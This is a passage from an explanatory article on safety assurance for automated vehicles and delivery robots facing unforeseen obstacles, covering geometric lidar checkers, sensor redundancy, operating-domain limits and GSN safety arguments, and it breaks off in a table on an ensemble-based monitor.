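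Early language-based detectors were much more limited. Delić and colleagues point out that one of them, VL4AD, depends on a hand-written dictionary of concepts, so its designers had to think of the relevant concepts in advance. Mu and colleagues say that such models have difficulty determining whether an object belongs where it is.

Newer models are much better at spatial questions. In *FlowBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 94 per cent of questions about which objects in real scenes are closer or further left, and people answered 87 per cent correctly. On questions that involve a distance limit, such as how many objects are near something, the model scored 86 per cent and people scored 71 per cent. On simulated scenes, however, people did better than all the untuned models. The comparison is only indicative because people and models answered different subsets of the questions.

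A model with a high average score can still make basic visual errors. *HumanSightBench* (2026) divides visual perception into 21 abilities. Every model it tested failed the same 62 per cent of counting questions and the same 25 per cent of questions about recognising contours. Asking a second vision-language model to check the first would not have caught these errors.

A monitor also has to be consistent. *HumanSightBench* gives each model three tries at a question and counts a pass if any of them is right. A model that is right on 80 per cent of single tries would pass 99 per cent of questions if its errors were independent. A monitor on the road can't benefit from extra tries in the same way, because nobody tells it which answer is right. Successive frames of one scene differ only slightly, so a team can test consistency by replaying recorded drives and counting how often the model's answer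 changes while the scene stays nearly the same.

The base-rate problem also applies here. A model that classifies one scene a second and misclassifies 3 per cent of ordinary scenes as dangerous gives a false alarm every 33 seconds. Such a model may be more useful for checking a fast monitor's alarms. If it rejected 97 per cent of the false alarms in the earlier example, the remaining ones would come about once a minute instead of every two seconds. If it also confirmed 97 per cent of the correct alarms, overall detection would fall from 95 to 92 per cent, and about one alarm in 160 would be correct.

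A slow model is too slow to use for deciding whether to brake for something close. If it takes two seconds to produce an answer, a car moving at 20 metres per second travels 40 metres in that time. The model can still help a stopped car choose what to do next, or direct a remote operator's attention. A faster component has to keep the car safe while the model runs.

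## Detecting obstacles without classifying them

The fast component that keeps a vehicle safe has to measure where obstacles are, but it doesn't have to recognise them. For example, a car can avoid a horse-drawn carriage even if it has no label for one.

In *Verifiable Obstacle Detection*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) formulate driving mathematically as reaching a destination while staying out of the sets of positions that obstacles occupy. Staying out of every set is the same as staying out of their union, so the planner needs to know which positions are occupied but doesn't need to classify the obstacles.

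Bansal and colleagues say a car can avoid an obstacle if it knows the distance to the obstacle's nearest part and a line on the road that it can't cross without a collision. Underestimating the distance makes the car brake early, but overestimating it may make the car hit something, so the design needs a firm limit on overestimates. Bansal and colleagues accept that labels help predict movement. A detector of occupied ground gives no warning that a carriage is about to pull out.

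### Safety scanners on warehouse robots

Many warehouse robots already detect obstacles without classifying them. A safety laser scanner sweeps a beam through a horizontal plane, usually not far above the floor, and measures the distance in every direction. Engineers define a protective zone around the robot, and the robot stops if anything enters that zone, whether a foot, a pallet or a dropped box.

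The zone has to be at least as long as the stopping distance. Suppose a robot travels at 2 m/s, takes 0.2 seconds to respond and brakes at 1.5 m/s². It covers 0.4 metres before braking and 1.33 metres while braking, so with a 0.2-metre margin the zone is 1.9 metres long. At 0.5 m/s, 0.4 metres is enough. The scanner therefore switches between zones as the robot changes speed.

The same rule would stop a car from driving in a city. At 20 m/s, with braking at 5 m/s², the zone would be more than 40 metres long and would nearly always contain a parked car, an oncoming vehicle or, on a bend, a lamp post. A warehouse operator can limit such obstructions by keeping aisles clear and training the staff.

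Even in a warehouse, the scanner detects only what crosses its plane. It can miss a tabletop above the beam and the edge of a loading dock below it. A robot that collects pallets has to drive up to them, so engineers shrink or mute part of the zone for that manoeuvre. They then need another way to check that the object ahead is a pallet.

### Occupancy grids and occupancy networks

An occupancy grid, a method roboticists have used since the 1980s, divides the surroundings into cells and stores the probability that each one contains something solid. Every sensor reading updates these probabilities. If a cell starts at 50 per cent, or odds of 1 to 1, and each lidar return from it multiplies the odds by 7/3, then after three returns the odds are 12.7 to 1, or 93 per cent. A beam that passes through the cell and hits something behind it lowers the odds.

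A cell that no beam has reached stays at 50 per cent, so the planner can tell unknown space from free space and slow down for unknown and occupied cells. The calculation treats readings as independent, though, so three returns from one puff of steam also give 93 per cent. Basic grids also assume that nothing moves, so moving objects leave smears unless the software discounts old readings.

An occupancy network is a neural network that predicts which cells of space, usually small cubes, are occupied. Many work from camera images alone, and some also predict how the contents of each cell are moving. Developers can make the training labels from lidar recordings without a list of object names.

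A network trained to detect obstacles without classifying them needs no list of object classes, but it still depends on its training data. If the lidar that supplies the labels gets no return from a glass door, the labels mark the doorway as free space and the network learns to do the same. Engineers also can't readily calculate the smallest object that such a network will always detect.

### Finding obstacles by geometry

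For an older, unlearned algorithm called Depth Clustering, Bansal and colleagues did make that calculation. The algorithm takes one vertical column of lidar beams at a time and works upwards from the lowest beam, which it assumes hits the road. For each pair of neighbouring points, it calculates the angle of the line between them:

α = arctan(Δ*z*/Δ*x*)

where Δ*z* is the difference in height and Δ*x* the horizontal distance. On a flat road the angle is zero. If it changes by more than a threshold, here 10 degrees, the algorithm marks the upper point as part of an obstacle, along with everything above it in the column.

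Suppose one beam hits the road 19 metres away and the next hits something 20 metres away, 0.3 metres above the road. The angle jumps from 0 to 17 degrees, so the algorithm reports an obstacle. With a rise of 0.1 metres, the angle would be 6 degrees and the algorithm would treat the point as road.

The method always detects an upright obstacle on flat ground if two neighbouring beams hit it, because the line between those two points is at 90 degrees. If the angle rises in two steps, from 0 to *a* and then from *a* to 90, one step must be at least 45 degrees, well above the threshold. An engineer can use the beam spacing to calculate how tall an obstacle must be at each distance for two beams to hit it. For the main lidar on the cars that recorded the Waymo Open Dataset, a public collection of drives, the minimum detectable height was below 0.5 metres everywhere within the 75-metre range. The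 obstacle must also be at least about 18 cm wide at 75 metres, or 5 cm at 20 metres.

Bansal and colleagues tested the algorithm on 16 clear-weather scenes from this dataset. Of 98,224 labelled obstacles, counted frame by frame, 7,565 were far enough away for the main lidar and posed a risk of collision. The algorithm met the detection requirements for 7,402 of these. The researchers inspected the other 163 by eye and concluded that the algorithm had missed nothing. They attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and 10 to one vehicle that the algorithm had split into several boxes.

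The same vehicles appear in frame after frame, so the 7,565 cases are not independent, and the rule of three cannot be used to put the miss rate below 1 in 2,500. All the labelled objects were vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists or of unknown type, so the test also provides little evidence about whether the detector would find chains or fallen cargo. The test counted misses but not false alarms, which matter just as much if a car brakes when the detector reports an obstacle.

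### A simple detector that checks a learned one

A geometric detector is too crude to drive a car, but it can check the driving software. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) presents such a checker.

The name comes from an established design in control engineering, in which a simple, trusted controller takes over when a more capable one fails. Here the capable part, called the mission layer, is Apollo 5.0, Baidu's driving software. The checker, or safety layer, works in four steps:

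1. It runs Depth Clustering on the lidar data.
2. It compares each obstacle found with the mission layer's list of objects.
3. If the list doesn't cover an obstacle, it calculates whether the two could meet before the car can stop, allowing for the fastest the obstacle could accelerate.
4. If they could, it brakes.

Bansal and colleagues prove that the car will not hit a stationary obstacle that the mission layer has missed, provided that the obstacle is tall enough and the car stays below the speed

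*v* = √((*aL*)² + 2*aD*) − *aL*

where *a* is the braking deceleration, *L* the longest processing delay and *D* the distance at which detection is certain, less a safety margin. For the rear of a car, 0.75 metres high, their simulated vehicle gets a limit of 17.7 m/s. Working backwards, that corresponds to a *D* of only 21 metres, although the simulated lidar has a range of 100 metres. Its beams are so far apart at longer distances that two might not hit the obstacle.

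The table shows how the limit changes when one value changes. The wet-road figure is invented. The ranges in haze and fog follow the paper's rule of thumb that lidar range falls tenfold in haze and a hundredfold in dense fog.

| Conditions | Speed limit |
|---|---|
| Values used in the simulation (*a* = 7.5 m/s², *L* = 0.01 s) | 17.7 m/s (64 km/h) |
| Delay of 0.048 s | 17.4 m/s (63 km/h) |
| Wet road, braking at 4 m/s² | 13.0 m/s (47 km/h) |
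| Haze, lidar range 10 m | 12.1 m/s (44 km/h) |
| Dense fog, lidar range 1 m | 3.6 m/s (13 km/h) |

The second row is there because the 0.01 seconds in the proof's worked example looks too short. The longest times that Bansal and colleagues measured for the checker's two parts add up to 0.048 seconds. The correction is small, but an assurance case should use the larger figure.

They then simulated a car approaching a stopped vehicle at eight speeds and ten distances, and deleted the vehicle from the mission layer's output. At starting speeds below the limit, the results were identical to those of a car that braked from the start, the best any checker could do. Above the limit, the car collided more often than it would have with immediate braking. When the mission layer worked correctly, the checker caused some extra braking for a vehicle in the next lane.

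The guarantee assumes that every beam that hits something solid returns, that at least one beam hits the road in front of the obstacle, and that data arrives on time and without loss. It also covers obstacles moving away from the car, but not those moving towards it or across its path. The proof covers only the step that separates obstacles from road, while the working system also groups points and filters out noise. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a collision with a real obstacle that the filter removed.

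A more serious gap for a safety reviewer is that the checker stops intervening once the mission layer reports the obstacle. In an example from Bansal and colleagues, if the mission layer detects a deer and still drives into it, the checker doesn't intervene, because hitting the deer may be better than hitting another vehicle. By the same logic, the checker would not have stopped the Waymo car from hitting the utility pole that its software had detected and scored as harmless.

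### What geometry misses, and what it can't judge

Some dangerous obstacles are thin enough for a lidar to miss. The 64 beams of the lidar in the dataset test are on average about 0.3 degrees apart, which is 5 or 6 cm at 10 metres, so a chain 1 cm thick can hang between two of them. A ladder protruding from the back of a van presents the same problem.

Bridges and overhead signs cause the opposite error. The detector has to ignore anything high enough to drive under, so it needs an estimate of the road's slope. If that estimate is off by 2 degrees, a bridge 75 metres ahead and 4.5 metres high can appear to be 1.9 metres above the road.

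A hole is hard to detect because the lidar looks across it at a shallow angle. If the lidar is 2.2 metres above the ground and a 1-metre-long hole starts 20 metres away, the beams can reach only the top 11 cm of the hole's far side, however deep it is. At 40 metres they can reach only the top 5 or 6 cm, and neighbouring beams are about 22 cm apart, so usually none will hit the far side.

Still water tends to reflect a laser beam away from the car, so the sensor may receive no return. Any returns it does receive come from a level surface. A geometric detector could therefore easily mistake a flooded road for an unusually smooth one, whereas the Waymo car that entered floodwater had at least detected the water. An occupancy grid works better if its designers leave cells without returns as "unknown", but a wet road at night also has many such cells.

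Steam from a manhole, exhaust on a cold morning and a drifting plastic bag all return a lidar signal like an obstacle's, though none of them blocks the road. Smoke isn't solid either, but it hides whatever is behind it, so a vehicle shouldn't drive through it just because it isn't solid.

Someone therefore has to decide what is safe to hit, which again requires classification. Suppose a car meets 1,000 harmless bags and wisps of steam for every solid object that the rest of its software has missed. A checker that brakes for everything would cause 1,000 needless stops for each collision it prevented. A filter that correctly dismisses 99 per cent of the harmless things would reduce the needless stops to 10. But if the filter also dismisses 1 per cent of solid objects, the checker will miss at least 1 per cent of them, and a proof about lidar geometry cannot lower that rate.

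A sensible compromise is to treat everything as solid until there is evidence that it isn't. If beams pass through a cloud and hit the road behind it, the car has evidence that the cloud isn't solid without having to classify it. The car can't tell from shape alone whether a cardboard box is empty, so it should slow down or go around the box.

### Why three sensors may fail together

Another way to catch a missed obstacle is to give the car several independent detectors and let them vote. With two-out-of-three voting, the car brakes if at least two of its three channels, for example camera, lidar and radar, report an obstacle. If each channel misses one obstacle in 1,000 and the failures are independent, the probability that two or more miss the same one is

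3*p*² − 2*p*³ = 3 × 0.001² − 2 × 0.001³ ≈ 3 in a million

Suppose 10 per cent of each channel's failures have a common cause that defeats all three. These shared failures add 0.1 × 0.001, or 100 in a million. The remaining failures add 3 × 0.0009², or about 2 in a million. The total is about 1 in 10,000, which is 34 times the figure for independent channels.

Channels can also fail together without sharing any fault, because some obstacles are hard for all of them to detect. Suppose one obstacle in ten is stationary, and each channel misses 0.91 per cent of stationary obstacles but only 0.01 per cent of moving ones. Each channel still misses one obstacle in 1,000 on average. Even if the channels fail independently for each kind of obstacle, two or more fail together eight times as often as in the simple calculation.

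| How each channel's failures arise | Obstacles missed by at least two channels, per million |
|---|---|
| Independently | 3 |
| Independently, but mostly on stationary obstacles | 25 |
| 10 per cent from a common cause | 102 |
| All from a common cause | 1,000 |

An object that nobody foresaw may be of a type that no channel can detect. If one obstacle in 10,000 is of such a type, the system will miss at least 100 obstacles in a million, even if each channel gets better at detecting ordinary obstacles.

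Voting can also discard a correct answer, much as the fusion software in Madala and Do's example dropped the lidar's detection of a pedestrian. If only one of the three channels reports an obstacle, the other two outvote it. Braking whenever any channel reports an obstacle would fix this, but the car would then also brake for every false alarm. If each channel gives a false alarm in one situation in 1,000, independently of the others, the car would brake needlessly in about 3,000 of every million situations, compared with about 3 under voting.

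### BMW's factor of 100

BMW used redundancy in this way to reduce the testing needed for its Personal Pilot L3, which lets drivers take their eyes off the road in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) explains the method with simplified figures. In one example, the car may fail no more than once in 2 million encounters with a partly blocked lane. Showing this by testing the complete car would take about 2 million encounters without a failure, which is impractical for such a rare situation.

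Werling and colleagues calculate how much less data the design requires using 1,000 encounters with pedestrians, in which three sensors fail 0, 1 and 2 times. They estimate each sensor's failure probability as (failures + 1)/(encounters + 2), which gives 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. With two-out-of-three voting and independent failures, the system fails in about 1.1 of every 100,000 encounters. Testing only the complete system would take roughly 100,000 encounters without a failure to give the same estimate, so they conclude that the design reduces the required data by a factor of 100.

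The arithmetic is right, but the result depends on assuming that the sensors fail independently. If no two sensors failed in the same encounter, applying the same formula directly to joint failures gives 1/1,002, about 90 times the claimed rate. The 1,000 encounters alone cannot show that joint failures are as rare as the calculation implies. Engineers need another reason to believe it, such as the fact that camera, lidar and radar work on different physical principles.

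Werling and colleagues call independence an assumption of a "first analysis" and give examples where it fails. Radar and lidar software can both have trouble separating a stationary object from the background, and rain reduces both detection distance and tyre grip. They therefore estimate sensor performance separately for each hazardous scenario, train the channels on separate datasets, and model even weak influences that affect several channels.

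To find those influences, they recommend varying several conditions at once on a test track. In a simulated example, changing one condition at a time over 100 runs failed to show that the other vehicle's orientation mattered. Testing all 16 combinations of four conditions six times each (96 runs) showed that it did, particularly in combination with speed.

These measures address only the common causes that someone has identified. Separate training datasets from the same roads may all lack horse-drawn carriages, and the test track will have one only if someone brings it. Werling and colleagues say they know of no method that can be claimed to find every hazardous scenario. The factor of 100 is therefore plausible for foreseen obstacles, where engineers have checked the dependence between channels, but it shouldn't be applied to unforeseen ones.

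A team can check for dependence more easily by testing on difficult objects. Suppose it collects 200 strange obstacles, and each of three channels misses 20 of them. If the channels were independent, two or more would miss the same object about 6 times. If the team finds 15 such objects, the channels share a weakness, and those objects are a good place to look for it. Making one channel geometric rather than learned should help, because it won't share the learned channels' gaps in training data, though like any lidar detector it will have trouble with flat and thin objects.

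### Narrower conditions and lower speed

Gansch and Adee recommend preventing uncertainty before trying to tolerate it, for example by restricting the operational design domain (ODD). They doubt that redundancy can do much about ontological uncertainty, because designers can build into a system only what they know.

BMW's restriction to traffic jams shows how much a narrow ODD can reduce risk. Werling and colleagues describe a simplified version of the system that doesn't operate in rain or construction sites and always follows another vehicle. A tree that falls across the motorway can therefore harm the car directly only if it lands between the car and the vehicle ahead. The researchers estimate about 6 such events per billion hours of driving, based on one recorded fall in ten years, which they double to be cautious. They accept this risk without any countermeasure.

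The vehicle in front gives similar protection against many things nobody has listed, since it will usually reach them first. This protection fails when the driver in front swerves around an obstacle at the last moment and reveals it to the car behind.

Lower speed helps with almost every kind of obstacle, whether or not the car can identify it. Suppose a car detects something 20 metres ahead, takes half a second to respond and brakes at 7 m/s². From 60 km/h it hits the obstacle at 39 km/h. From 50 km/h it hits at 11 km/h, and from 40 km/h it stops with more than 5 metres to spare.

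Both measures make the product less useful. In Werling and colleagues' first simulation of the partly blocked lane, the risk exceeds the entire risk budget, mainly because of the car's speed. They reject a lower general speed limit because it would make the system available too rarely. Instead, they limit how much faster the car may travel than traffic in neighbouring lanes, because queues there cause vehicles to block the lane. This keeps most of the benefit but, unlike a general speed limit, depends on having understood the cause of the hazard.

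A narrower ODD can also raise the standard the system must meet. BMW requires its system to cause fewer injuries than human drivers would in the same conditions, so the permitted risk is lower where people drive more safely. The car must also recognise when it is leaving the ODD. A system that is not allowed to operate in rain needs a reliable rain detector, and one that is not allowed to enter construction sites must recognise them even when they have no signs or cones.

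## Building the assurance argument

No safety team can prove that it has identified every hazard for a car or robot on public streets, however long it searches. Checking its list for gaps would require a second list that is already complete, and a single unexpected hazard would show that the first list was incomplete.

In *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, Burton and Herd write the ideal claim as a contract. For every input *i* that meets the assumptions *A*, the output of the model *M* must meet the guarantee *G*:

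*A*(*i*) ⇒ *G*(*i*, *M*(*i*))

Learned models always make some errors, so Burton and Herd replace the contract with a limit on how often it fails. That frequency depends on how often each kind of input occurs in use, and nobody knows this for kinds they have never thought of. Suppose a detector fails on 10 of 10,000 test images, or 0.1 per cent, and no test image shows a horse-drawn carriage. If one street image in 2,000 does show a carriage and the detector misses every one, the true failure rate is about 0.15 per cent.

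A claim in three parts can take the place of "all hazards":

- The search for hazards was adequate.
- The risk from whatever the search missed is below a stated limit.
- When a surprise occurs, the vehicle usually gets through it without serious harm, and the developers learn from it.

Gansch and Adee similarly hold that developers can never completely disregard ontological uncertainty in an open environment, so the safety case should include an argument that they have dealt with it properly.

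"Adequate" needs a definition, or any search will qualify. A team might decide in advance to keep searching until two independent methods have each gone 200 hours without finding a new hazardous type. A reviewer can check a rule like that. Without one, teams tend to stop searching when they run out of time in the schedule.

### Four ways to deal with uncertainty

Gansch and Adee sort the available measures into four means, which they adapt from an older scheme for dealing with faults in computer systems:

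- Prevention keeps uncertainty out, for example through a simpler design or a narrower ODD.
- Removal finds uncertainty and reduces it, either during development, through safety analysis, or during use, by observing vehicles in the field.
- Tolerance keeps the system safe despite uncertainty, for example with overlapping sensors or networks that estimate their own uncertainty.
- Forecasting estimates how much uncertainty remains, which helps in deciding whether to release the product.

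They consider tolerance "hardly able to cope" with ontological uncertainty and think removal during use suits that uncertainty better, yet they also call tolerance necessary for unforeseen scenarios. Both statements make sense if some kinds of tolerance need less prior knowledge than others. For example, a network that estimates its own uncertainty depends heavily on its training data, while a robot that stops for anything solid depends only on its designers knowing that solid things get in the way.

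Removal during use can begin only after a vehicle or robot has encountered the surprise. Suppose 1,000 delivery robots each travel 20 km a day, and one kind of surprise occurs once in 100,000 km. The fleet meets it every five days on average. If a repair takes 30 days and the robots keep running, they will meet it about six more times in that period. Tolerance therefore has to limit the harm from the first few encounters, and removal can then prevent later ones.

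### Goal Structuring Notation

Engineers often draw an assurance case as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). It has a few standard elements:

- A goal is a claim, such as "the robot stops before hitting solid objects".
- A strategy explains how the engineers split a goal into smaller goals.
- A solution is a piece of evidence, such as a test report.
- Context gives definitions and conditions, such as the ODD.
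- An assumption is a statement that the argument relies on without proving it.

Arrows run from the top goal down through strategies and smaller goals until every branch ends in evidence. A reader can follow the arrows from any claim to whatever supports it.

An assurance argument can be weak even when its diagram is neat, so Burton and Herd follow a method by Hawkins and colleagues and check at each step whether the context is valid, whether the evidence is sound and whether the smaller claims imply the larger one. They apply these checks to the claim that an OOD monitor makes a pedestrian detector safer, and find problems with all three. Engineers can't define unfamiliar inputs precisely without first defining familiar ones. Unfamiliar inputs are rare, so tests provide little evidence of how well the monitor works. Nobody knows what share of the detector's failures these inputs cause.

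For the first problem, Burton and Herd suggest the simpler requirement of detecting every obstacle, human or not, so the team doesn't have to define "pedestrian" completely. A small robot can meet this requirement more easily than a car because it can stop within a metre or two.

### An argument for a delivery robot

In this example, whose figures are all invented, a 40-kilogram robot delivers parcels along pavements. It travels at up to 1.5 metres per second, responds within 0.3 seconds and brakes at 1.5 m/s², so it needs at most 0.45 + 0.75 = 1.2 metres to stop. A lidar measures the shape of the ground ahead, and the robot stops for anything solid within 2 metres, regardless of its classifier's output.

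The top of the argument, in GSN terms, is:

- Goal G1: obstacles of unlisted kinds cause no more than one injury per million kilometres.
- Context C1: the robot operates on the mapped pavements of one district, in dry daylight.
- Context C2: "unlisted" means absent from the team's list of obstacles on the day of release.
- Strategy S1: argue from prevention, removal, tolerance and forecasting.

The strategy leads to six smaller goals. The table gives the evidence for each and marks every assumption with an A.

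| Goal | Evidence | Assumption | Evidence the assumption needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| G2, prevention: the robot stays on mapped pavements and within its speed limit | Location and speed logs | A1: the map shows every stair and canal edge | A survey on foot, repeated after roadworks |
| G3, removal before release: the search for unlisted obstacles was adequate | The search log and the stopping rule | A2: the search methods don't all overlook the same things | Counts of how far their finds overlap |
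| G4, tolerance: the robot stops in time for at least 99 per cent of unlisted obstacles in its path | A calculation of the smallest object the lidar always detects, braking tests and a trial with 300 strange objects | A3: the trial objects are no easier to detect than those on real pavements | Objects chosen by outsiders, and comparison with later finds |
| G5, tolerance: stopping does not create a worse danger | Tests at road crossings and in crowds | A4: a remote operator can move a stopped robot within a minute | Response times, including during network faults |
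| G6, forecasting: the expected number of injuries is within the limit | The calculation below | A5: the streets stay like those in the trial. A6: at most one contact in 20 causes an injury | Monthly comparison with the trial, and impact tests with adult and child dummies |
| G7, removal during use: the team promptly repairs the cause of each surprise or closes the affected streets | Repair times during the trial | A7: somebody notices each surprise | Contact sensors, a public phone number and random checks of recordings |

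There is one more assumption, A8, that G2 to G7 together are enough to establish G1.

The forecast for G6 starts with how often the robot meets something unlisted. In 20,000 km of supervised trials, it had 12 unlisted obstacles in its path. Allowing for chance, the true average for that distance could be as high as 19.4 (a 95 per cent upper limit), or about one per 1,000 km. The robot also stopped for all 300 strange objects, so by the rule of three it fails for at most 1 per cent. With A6, the expected number of injuries per million kilometres is at most

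1,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.5

This is half the permitted number. Each of the first two figures has a 5 per cent chance of being too low, so confidence in the result is at least 90 per cent if the assumptions hold.

Suppose someone has left a rolled-up carpet across the pavement. The classifier has no label for it, but the lidar detects a solid shape 25 cm high, and the robot stops with 0.8 metres to spare. A remote operator steers it around the carpet, and the team receives the recording. If carpets are not on the list, the team adds them and looks for related objects it may have missed.

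Two children holding a skipping rope across the pavement are a harder case, because the lidar may get no return from the rope. If the 300 trial objects were all boxes, toys and furniture, A3 is false and the robot may fail more often than the forecast allows. At a failure rate of 3 per cent, expected injuries rise to 1.5 per million kilometres, and the argument fails. A bumper that cuts the motor on contact would reduce the harm, but the team would have to test it with ropes.

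There is a different gap when a dog's trailing lead catches in a wheel from the side. The lead was never in the robot's path, so G4 does not cover it, and neither does any other goal. A8 is false in this case. A reviewer can find gaps like this by looking for ways the robot could injure someone while G2 to G7 all remain true.

### What standards and guidance require

Several standards and guides can help a team build such an argument, though none was written only for pavement robots. ISO 21448 covers road vehicles, but Burton and Herd consider its concepts useful for a much wider range of systems. ISO published the current edition in June 2022. ISO's *Véhicules routiers — Sécurité de la fonction attendue* lists a second edition as an approved project, which had reached the working-draft stage by July 2026.

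UL 4600, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (UL, 2023), is an American standard built around a safety case. It covers vehicles that operate without human supervision. The third edition added driverless lorries, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023), and was still the most recent in June 2026.

ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), which covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles, defines an AI model as one that makes inferences or predictions "without being completely defined by human knowledge". The delivery robot's classifier fits that definition, but its geometric stopping rule does not. ISO/TS 5083 covers the design and testing of whole automated driving systems. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (Cieslik, Expósito Jiménez and colleagues, 2023) lists it as under development, and ISO published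 it in 2025. A publicly available specification (PAS) or technical specification (TS) needs less agreement among ISO's members than a full standard.

The University of York has published two free guides. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems, 2021) covers a single learned component, and SACE (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments, 2022) covers the whole system.

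| Document | Scope | What it offers on unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Vehicle functions | Explore for unknown hazardous scenarios, treat each find as known, and show that the remaining risk is low enough |
| UL 4600 | Whole product | A safety case, with measurements that the manufacturer collects, evaluates and uses for improvement |
| ISO/TS 5083 | Whole driving system | A safety case built on safe design, verification and validation |
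| SACE | Whole system | A stage on operation outside the defined conditions |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI components | Monitoring of the component throughout its life |
| AMLAS | One learned component | Requirements on the data, and tests with data kept apart from training |

ISO/PAS 8800 and AMLAS both start from existing safety requirements for the whole system. If those requirements leave out horse-drawn carriages, a team can follow either document faithfully and still have no carriages in its data. The argument about unknown hazards therefore has to begin at the level of the whole vehicle or robot.

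### SMIRK, an emergency brake for pedestrians

Few companies publish complete safety cases. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents one for SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system that runs in a driving simulator. The team followed all six stages of AMLAS and produced the 34 documents and datasets it prescribes.

When the radar detects an object that the car would hit within four seconds, SMIRK runs a YOLOv5 detector on the camera image to look for a pedestrian. If the detector finds one, an OOD monitor checks whether the image resembles the training data, using an autoencoder, a kind of reconstruction network. Simple rules then reject impossible results, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. The car brakes only if the detection passes both checks.

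The ODD covers only a rural single-lane road in clear daylight, with a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Even so, the team generated 4,928 scenarios with pedestrians, 616 for each of eight human figures. Another 100 scenarios had unfamiliar objects, 20 for each of five basic shapes.

The main numerical requirements on the detector are:

- at least 93 per cent accuracy for pedestrians within 80 metres
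- no more than 7 per cent of pedestrians missed within 50 metres
- no more than 0.1 per cent false detections per image within 80 metres
- in 99 per cent of five-image sequences, no pedestrian within 80 metres missed in more than one image

The second and fourth requirements don't match. If the detector misses 7 per cent of pedestrians and its misses are independent, it will miss the pedestrian in at most one image in only 95.8 per cent of five-image sequences. To reach 99 per cent, it could miss no more than about 3.3 per cent of pedestrians. The relation changes if misses come in runs, so a reviewer would want results for both requirements.

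The monitor's place in the sequence matters more for unknown unknowns. It runs only after the detector has reported a pedestrian, and it can only prevent braking, for example when the detector has mistaken a traffic cone for a person. It can't help if the detector misses someone, and it may reject a real pedestrian who looks unlike the training data, such as someone in a carnival costume.

Borg and colleagues chose this design because SMIRK assists a human driver, who can still brake if the system misses a pedestrian but can do almost nothing if it brakes suddenly for no reason. A driverless car has no driver to brake after a miss, so a team that copied the monitor into one would need a new hazard analysis.

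The evidence on unfamiliar objects is thin. Borg and colleagues kept two of the shapes, a cube and a pyramid, for the final verification, which gives 40 scenarios. Even if SMIRK ignored the shapes in all 40, the rule of three would only put the failure rate below 7.5 per cent, and only for cubes and pyramids. They also warn that using a simulator particularly limits the validity of examples without pedestrians. The human figures were split better, because the detector was trained on three adults and the verification data included a child and a construction worker who were not in the training data.

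They also had several reviewers inspect the requirements document separately, and used capture–recapture on the overlap between the reviewers' findings to estimate how much work remained. A team could apply the same method to a list of hazards to support a claim like G3.

### From detector errors to crashes

Borg and colleagues took the 93 per cent requirement for SMIRK from an example in AMLAS and checked it in simulation. They did not derive it from a tolerable number of crashes. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) offers a GSN template for connecting such a requirement to a tolerable number of crashes.

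The template starts with a limit on crashes caused by perception errors and treats it as a budget. Engineers list situations in which a particular pattern of errors would cause a crash, such as turning left while failing to detect an oncoming car. For each one they estimate three quantities, and the results must fit within the budget:

budget ≥ Σ (exposure × error rate × crash rate) + residual

Exposure is how often the situation occurs, the error rate is how often the dangerous pattern of errors occurs in that situation, and the crash rate is how often that pattern leads to a crash. The residual covers crashes that fit no listed pattern.

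The error rate depends on conditions such as rain, so engineers estimate it separately for each condition. Suppose the dangerous pattern occurs in one left turn in 100 million in dry weather and one in a million in rain, and 10 per cent of turns are in rain. The overall rate is 0.9 × 0.00000001 + 0.1 × 0.000001, or about 1.1 in 10 million. Rain accounts for about 92 per cent of that rate, so improving performance in dry weather would barely reduce it.

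The template also links error rates in single images to error rates in sequences. If a detector misses a car in one image out of ten and the misses are independent, it misses the car in all five images of a five-image sequence once in 100,000 sequences. Salay and colleagues consider independence reasonable for some errors caused by rain or snow. The assumption fails when the car's reflective surface causes the misses, because the same problem recurs in every image. In the worst case, the detector then misses the car in all five images in one sequence out of ten.

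Their formula for statistical error adds a margin of *z*√(*m*(1 − *m*)/*N*) to the error rate *m* measured on *N* images. It needs care when a test finds no errors, because *m* and the margin are then both zero, and so is the upper limit. For 1,000 independent images without an error, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.3 per cent, which is safer to use.

Unknown unknowns belong mainly in the residual, where the template has its weakest evidence. Salay and colleagues suggest using an NHTSA list of pre-crash scenarios that covers 99.4 per cent of reported light-vehicle crashes, and basing the residual on the other 0.6 per cent. They state their assumption that crash data from human drivers also apply to automated driving.

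That assumption is doubtful, but an error in it does not always make the result badly wrong. Suppose crashes of listed kinds use 99.4 per cent of the budget, leaving a residual of 0.6 per cent, and a tenth of all crashes are of unlisted kinds. The total is then 0.994/0.9, or about 1.10, times the budget, even though there are about 18 times as many unlisted crashes as the residual allowed. If half of all crashes are of unlisted kinds, the total is about twice the budget.

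A list of crash scenarios also doesn't include every way software can fail within them. The Tempe crash fits an ordinary scenario, a pedestrian crossing the road, but the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path when it reclassified her as a bicycle, an error no human driver would make. The template addresses such errors with a separate claim that the listed error patterns include every dangerous one in each scenario. Salay and colleagues suggest supporting this claim with failure analysis and with random simulations, in which engineers check that every crash contains a listed pattern.

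### A monitor for unknown obstacles

Some published arguments address ontological uncertainty directly. *Safety Assurance with Ensemble-based Uncertainty Estimation and overlapping alternative Predictions* (Eilers, Burton and colleagues, 2023) uses GSN to argue that a learned agent's risk of hitting an obstacle is sufficiently low. The agent learned by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) to cross a 10-by-10 grid containing 10 obstacles.

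The monitor compares the moves that an ensemble of such agents would make and raises an alarm if they disagree. But agents also disagree when two routes are equally good, for example when the goal lies diagonally ahead and they can move only along rows and columns. To correct for this, the monitor replaces the unknown obstacle with a familiar one, measures the disagreement again and subtracts this second measurement from the first. The remaining disagreement should be due to the obstacle's unfamiliarity.

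| | Unknown obstacle hit (per 1,000) | False alarms (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 41.6 | None |
| Disagreement only | 3.9 | 11.5 |
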